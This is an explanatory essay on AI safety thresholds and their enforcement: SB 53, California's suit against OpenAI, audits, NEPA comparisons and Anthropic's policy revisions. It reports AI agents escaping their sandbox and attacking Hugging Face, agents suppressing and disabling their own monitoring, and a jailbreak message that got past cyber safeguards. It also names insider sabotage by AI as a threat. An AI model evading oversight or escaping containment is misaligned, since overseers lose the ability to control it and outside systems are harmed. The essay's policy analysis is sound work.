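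For that level, OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misuse and safeguards against misaligned behavior during large-scale internal use. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting the internal safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

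The disagreement was over a condition that the framework did not state clearly. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. A reader might think that High cyber capability alone triggered the internal safeguards, but OpenAI had meant them to apply only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

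Under OpenAI's interpretation, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that its proxy tests and internal experts had found no sign of it, but conceded in the system card that it had no robust test for it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI thus used two standards of proof for one model. It treated the model as having High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it hadn't found enough evidence of it. If it had applied the first standard to both, it would probably have had to add the internal safeguards. The system card shows that this would have made a practical difference. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months, and thought the results suggested that the model was unlikely to misbehave.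 But it checked their activity only afterwards, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report.

The extra condition in OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to sabotage a company from inside. But readers learned of the condition from a note accompanying the model it exempted. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a court would have to decide what the framework required.

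No court has done so in a public case. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A federal agency in the same position would have had to defend its interpretation if opponents with standing had sued. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring regulators to interpret an ambiguous commitment in favor of the stronger safeguard until the developer publishes a clearer text. Developers would then have a reason to find ambiguities in their own commitments early.

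### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the company's models escaped testing and attacked Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also claims public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, and argues that testing dangerous models without enough monitoring endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

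SB 53 was a poor fit because its duty to report incidents is narrow. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's compute threshold, which McCandlish blamed for the gap, was therefore at most part of the problem. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

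SB 53 could still support the state's case. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices, so a plaintiff can use it to enforce other statutes. If the state proved that OpenAI had broken SB 53, it could argue that the violation was also unfair competition.

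California wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. It also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. A hundred misleading statements would bring a combined penalty of $500,000, but if each of a million misled customers counted separately, it would be $5 billion. The court orders may matter more, since they could impose safeguards that SB 53 leaves to the company.

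OpenAI has responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The fact that other companies have the same problem is a good argument for a law that covers all of them, but it is a weaker defense against the charge of misleading the public, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own precautions.

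The investigation also showed how hard it can be to obtain a record. The attorney general served a subpoena at the end of September, and the complaint says OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. According to Xinhua, OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state still has to prove these allegations. In a NEPA case, the agency must produce its record at the start, so opponents don't need a subpoena to see it.

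A few days earlier, four nonprofit organizations filed the nearest AI equivalent to a suit by an environmental group. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs want a court to stop further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property, which is harder than showing that a member fishes in a river.

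The nonprofits are also asking for much more than a NEPA plaintiff can get. A judge in a NEPA case asks whether an agency studied a danger properly, and can send the decision back if it didn't. This case has no agency decision to review, so the judge would have to consider whether frontier AI development is too dangerous to continue. The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These warnings are strong evidence that the companies take the risk seriously, but they don't establish which precautions the law requires. A court could more easily decide a narrower claim, such as that a company skipped a test it had promised.

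### Reviewers, inspectors and auditors

Other people could examine a developer's judgment without waiting for a lawsuit. How useful they are depends on what they can see and what they can make the developer do.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewer whom the developer invites | What the developer agrees to share | Nothing |
| Evaluator embedded in the company | Internal records, staff and daily work, if the agreement is broad | Nothing, unless a law or contract gives the evaluator that power |
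| Independent auditor under Illinois law, from 2028 | Evidence of whether the developer follows its commitments | The audit itself is compulsory; changes would depend on the company or the state |
| State attorney general | Documents, by subpoena | Nothing directly, but can ask a court for orders and penalties |
| EU AI Office | Documents, and the model itself | Safeguards, restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines |

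Outside reviewers can find problems quickly when a developer gives them access. OpenAI gave the British government's AI Security Institute early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. In about ten hours, the institute's testers found a single message that, with enough retries, could get past the model's cyber safeguards on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI disclosed the result and released the model anyway, arguing that its other protections would catch people who used such methods. The testers had access only because OpenAI chose to give it, and they had no power to delay the release.

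Evaluators embedded in AI companies could see more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, where they can watch the work and read the logs without arranging a visit. METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data was a step in this direction, but the company controlled what METR could publish. An evaluator who depends on the company for access also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Public funding, regular rotation and a legal right to report to the state would help keep evaluators independent.

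Another reason to embed evaluators in AI companies is that they could check whether the logs are complete while the models are being tested. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Boone reports that OpenAI found some of its internal agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable the monitoring. A court or auditor who arrives months later may therefore find an incomplete record.

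Audits come later but are harder to refuse. The Illinois law requires them every year, so a developer can't opt out. An audit can establish whether the developer ran the tests it promised and applied the safeguards its framework required. It is less useful for deciding whether the framework set the right threshold. Several generations of models can also appear between annual audits. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, they may prefer lenient ones, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its own system for evaluating AI.

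A hazard scale set by the government would go further, because an agency would make the first judgment instead of the developer. At present each company rates its own models on its own scale. OpenAI, for example, classifies GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. With a government scale, the agency would define the levels and rate each model, so the same rating would carry the same duties for every company. The agency would need the right to test unreleased models and enough skilled staff to do so before the results went out of date.

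The EU already does this for chemicals, where the Commission sets binding hazard classifications for some substances on the advice of scientific experts. In 2020 it classified certain powder forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. Manufacturers sued, and in 2022 the General Court annulled the classification because the experts had not considered all the relevant factors in judging a key study. The Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2025. The manufacturers could challenge the classification because the Commission had made a formal decision and published its reasons, but the dispute took more than five years.

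An AI agency would need a much faster appeals process. It could give a model a provisional rating within weeks, apply the matching safeguards at once and let the developer seek a second opinion from an independent panel. Outsiders should have the same right to appeal when they think a rating is too low, or the agency will mostly hear from companies that want their ratings lowered. Courts could then review the panel's reasoning, with the test results and both sides' arguments already in the record.

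## Revising a threshold

Thresholds for AI need regular revision because better algorithms make compute figures obsolete, models become too capable for existing tests to measure, and people find ambiguous wording when they apply the thresholds. But an organization can often rewrite a threshold that is about to bind it.

A revision to a threshold may be a correction, which makes it better at identifying the danger its drafters had in mind, or a retreat, which makes the duty easier to avoid while the danger stays the same. Outsiders can seldom prove the motive for a revision, but they can check when it was made, whether it loosened the duty, what evidence supported it and who approved it.

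American courts apply a modest version of this check to federal agencies. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a case about swearing on television, the Supreme Court held that an agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy. The agency doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better, but it must give a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings.

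### NEPA's changing definition

For about 40 years, agencies used the context and intensity factors in the Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 rule to judge whether effects were significant. The test has changed several times since 2020.

| Year | What happened | Test for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | CEQ defined "significantly" | Context, and ten factors for intensity |
| 2020 | CEQ replaced the definition | The affected environment and the degree of the effects, with four considerations |
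| 2023 | Congress amended NEPA | A "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" requires an EIS, but "significant" has no definition |
| 2024 | CEQ restored context and intensity | Context, and eight factors for intensity |
| 2025 | A court struck down the 2024 rule, and CEQ withdrew all its NEPA rules | Each agency's own procedures |

The 2020 rule's four considerations were short- and long-term effects, good and bad effects, public health and safety, and violations of environmental law. CEQ dropped uncertainty, controversy and precedent from the list. Dropping uncertainty was a serious loss, since an agency that doesn't know how much harm a project will do has a good reason to study it. Dropping controversy is easier to defend, because courts had already interpreted it as scientific dispute rather than public opposition, so it largely overlapped with uncertainty.

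In 2024, under a president of the other party, CEQ brought back uncertainty but not controversy or precedent. A change that survives a transfer of power to people who opposed the rest of the package was probably a correction. By that standard, dropping controversy and precedent in the 2020 rule was probably a correction, while dropping uncertainty was a retreat.

Congress left "significant" undefined in the 2023 amendments, so the argument over its meaning continued. In February 2025 a federal judge in North Dakota struck down the 2024 rule, ruling that CEQ had no power to issue binding rules, and CEQ withdrew its rules the same month.

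No single definition now applies across the government. An official has to consult the statute, the agency's own procedures and court decisions, many of which interpret the 1978 factors. Several agencies that rewrote their procedures in mid-2025 used wording close to that of the 2020 rule. The permitting law of December 2026 requires agencies to rewrite their procedures by June 2027, so the current definitions may not last long and are worth checking against the new statute.

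### A change eight days before activation

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since it published the first version in September 2023. One of the shortest revisions narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), dated March 31, covered most risks from insiders and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14 and excluded all "sophisticated" insiders. Eight days later, the company activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

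The new definition of "sophisticated" depends on access rather than skill. It includes anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer with no training in espionage could qualify. The standard therefore no longer covers the employees best placed to steal a model.

Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that required this security. For weapons, it argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. For automated research, it said the main danger was an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft. The second argument is sound, but the first is weaker because one employee could give everyone an unguarded model by posting the weights online.

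Anthropic called the revision minor and published a marked-up copy, but its explanation cites no evidence that had emerged since March. Outsiders can't tell whether the company had rethought the threat or could not meet the old standard in time.

### From promises to plans

The February 2026 revision was much larger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. By version 2.2, the policy specified that if neither the required safeguards nor equivalent temporary measures were possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training equally capable models until its security was good enough.

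Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced these promises with the company's own plans and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. The company cited a collective action problem, in which the world might become less safe if it paused while careless rivals continued. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

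Critics can reply that the old policy already covered this situation. Its footnote on careless rivals let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. The rewrite also narrowed the promise to delay in cases where no rival had behaved badly. Anthropic now commits to delay only if it has good evidence that it is clearly ahead, or that all its close competitors have the risk under control.

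Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might. That is true, but it shows only that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would set a company back the most, which is also when the company most wants to revise the promise.

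In return, Anthropic took on new duties to publish regular risk reports and safety goals, so outsiders gained information as the promise of restraint weakened. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company also announced a voluntary pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. But Anthropic can end this pause whenever it likes, whereas the old policy set conditions for resuming.

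The rewrite also changed several details that a reader could easily miss.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that people with basic training might make | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Chemical or biological, with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Lower threshold for AI research | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | None |
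| Deadline for publishing a revised policy | Before the changes take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

Anthropic removed the lower threshold for AI research at a suspicious time. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Under version 2.2, the company had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise.

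The practical loss was smaller than the timing suggests. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it had already adopted, and a written case that it had controlled the risks from misaligned models. Version 3.0 recommends a similar case for any system that could plausibly sabotage high-stakes work. This is one of the recommendations that Anthropic says it can't promise to follow on its own, though it expects to meet this one.

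### Three versions of the AI-research test

Version 3.0 set the remaining AI-research threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that it meant doubling the rate of progress.

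That reading is much harder to satisfy. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster, while METR found that overall progress had only about doubled. Even so, the choice looks like a correction, because in 2025, well before the company was close to crossing the threshold, it had defined the threshold by the rate of progress.

Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes". One was to the baseline rate of progress. In version 2.2, the company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so double that rate meant growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year. In version 3.1, it instead compared progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and gave 9-fold a year as an example. Growth of 200-fold in a year would be 1.5 times the older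 baseline rate but 2.4 times the rate in the newer example, so this change could have made the threshold easier to cross.

In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the test harder to meet by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate the company has observed without significant AI help. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed to 70 percent of that earlier peak, but AI raised it to 150 percent. Progress would then be 150 / 70 ≈ 2.1 times as fast as without AI, which meets the April test, but it would not meet the July test because it is only 1.5 times the earlier peak.

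Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at its old pace rather than accelerate. The reason is coherent, but the change came a month before the company estimated that its speed-up was just below 2, and four months before it announced that it had met the threshold. Since it eventually met the harder test, the revision can at most have delayed the announcement.

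### Who can change the legal thresholds

The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the Act gives it. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission has not changed the threshold since the Act became law in 2024.

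The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend it. Those trends could justify raising or lowering it. If the threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, it should fall as developers learn to do more with less compute, but if it is meant to mark the most advanced current models, it should rise as ordinary models pass 10^25. The Commission would need to decide which purpose the threshold serves before it could defend a new figure.

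California's Department of Technology has less power. SB 53 requires it to review the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend updates, but only the legislature can change them. The legislature has not changed the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The first review is due by January 1, 2027. McCandlish's disclosure about Claude's training compute came four weeks before that deadline and is the kind of evidence the review should consider.

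Any change will still be slow. A bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, and by then better algorithms may have offset much of the effect of lowering the threshold. The European procedure is faster, but it also makes the threshold easier to loosen, because no new law is needed.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers that make a material change to their own frameworks to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can examine the justification, but only after the change is made, and nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

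### Five rules for revision

Developers should announce a looser threshold before any model is near it. Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security standard came far too late to meet this requirement. At the current pace of development, however, some model is nearly always close to some threshold, so a strict ban on loosening thresholds when a model is near would also block useful corrections. A more practical rule would let tighter thresholds apply at once but apply looser ones only to models whose training starts after the announcement. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against the wider group of insiders covered by the earlier standard, or admit that it couldn't. CEQ's 2020 and 2024 rules were similarly mandatory only for reviews that began after they took effect.

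Publishing a marked-up text lets readers find changes that the summary leaves out. Anthropic provides one for every 2026 revision except version 3.0, which changed the most. A markup of a complete rewrite might show little more than all the old text deleted and all the new text added. A table listing each old threshold and duty beside its replacement would work better in that case, and would have made it obvious that the entry-level researcher threshold was gone.

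A developer should also state what it has learned since it set the old threshold. Anthropic did this fairly well in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to provide the required sixfold safety buffer. It then relaxed both requirements, explaining that the schedule had encouraged rushed work and that nobody could yet calculate the buffer with confidence. Relaxing a rule just after breaking it invites suspicion, but readers could at least judge the explanation. The Dutch government was less convincing in 2025, when it proposed returning to the nitrogen threshold of 1 mole that had failed in court. It gave a different reason for the figure this time, which suggests that it chose the figure before the reason.

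The first assessment after a revision should apply the old and new tests side by side, because a model may cross one threshold but not the other. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, revised in May 2026, is an example. Previously, a model had to "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Now it must replace scarce specialists, but the weapon need only be about as bad as COVID-19. The revision raised the required help and lowered the required harm, so a model could cross either threshold without crossing the other. For example, a model that greatly helped a team make an exceptionally deadly weapon, without replacing its specialists, would cross only the old one. Evaluators could reuse much of the same evidence for both tests, so the comparison should take little extra work. Anthropic's August risk report, which included sections on both revised thresholds,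 is a natural place to publish such results.

Someone other than the developer should approve any loosening of a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, but it cannot veto the policy. An independent approver might well have accepted the July change to the AI-research test, because the reason for it was coherent, but would have had good grounds to question the exclusion of insiders in May 2025.

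An approver independent of the developer can still reverse itself, as the Council on Environmental Quality did under successive presidents. An approver with fixed terms and a duty to publish its reasons would be harder to sway. Until a regulator has the role of approving changes, a developer could give an outside reviewer 30 days to comment on a proposed loosening and publish its response to the comments before the change takes effect.
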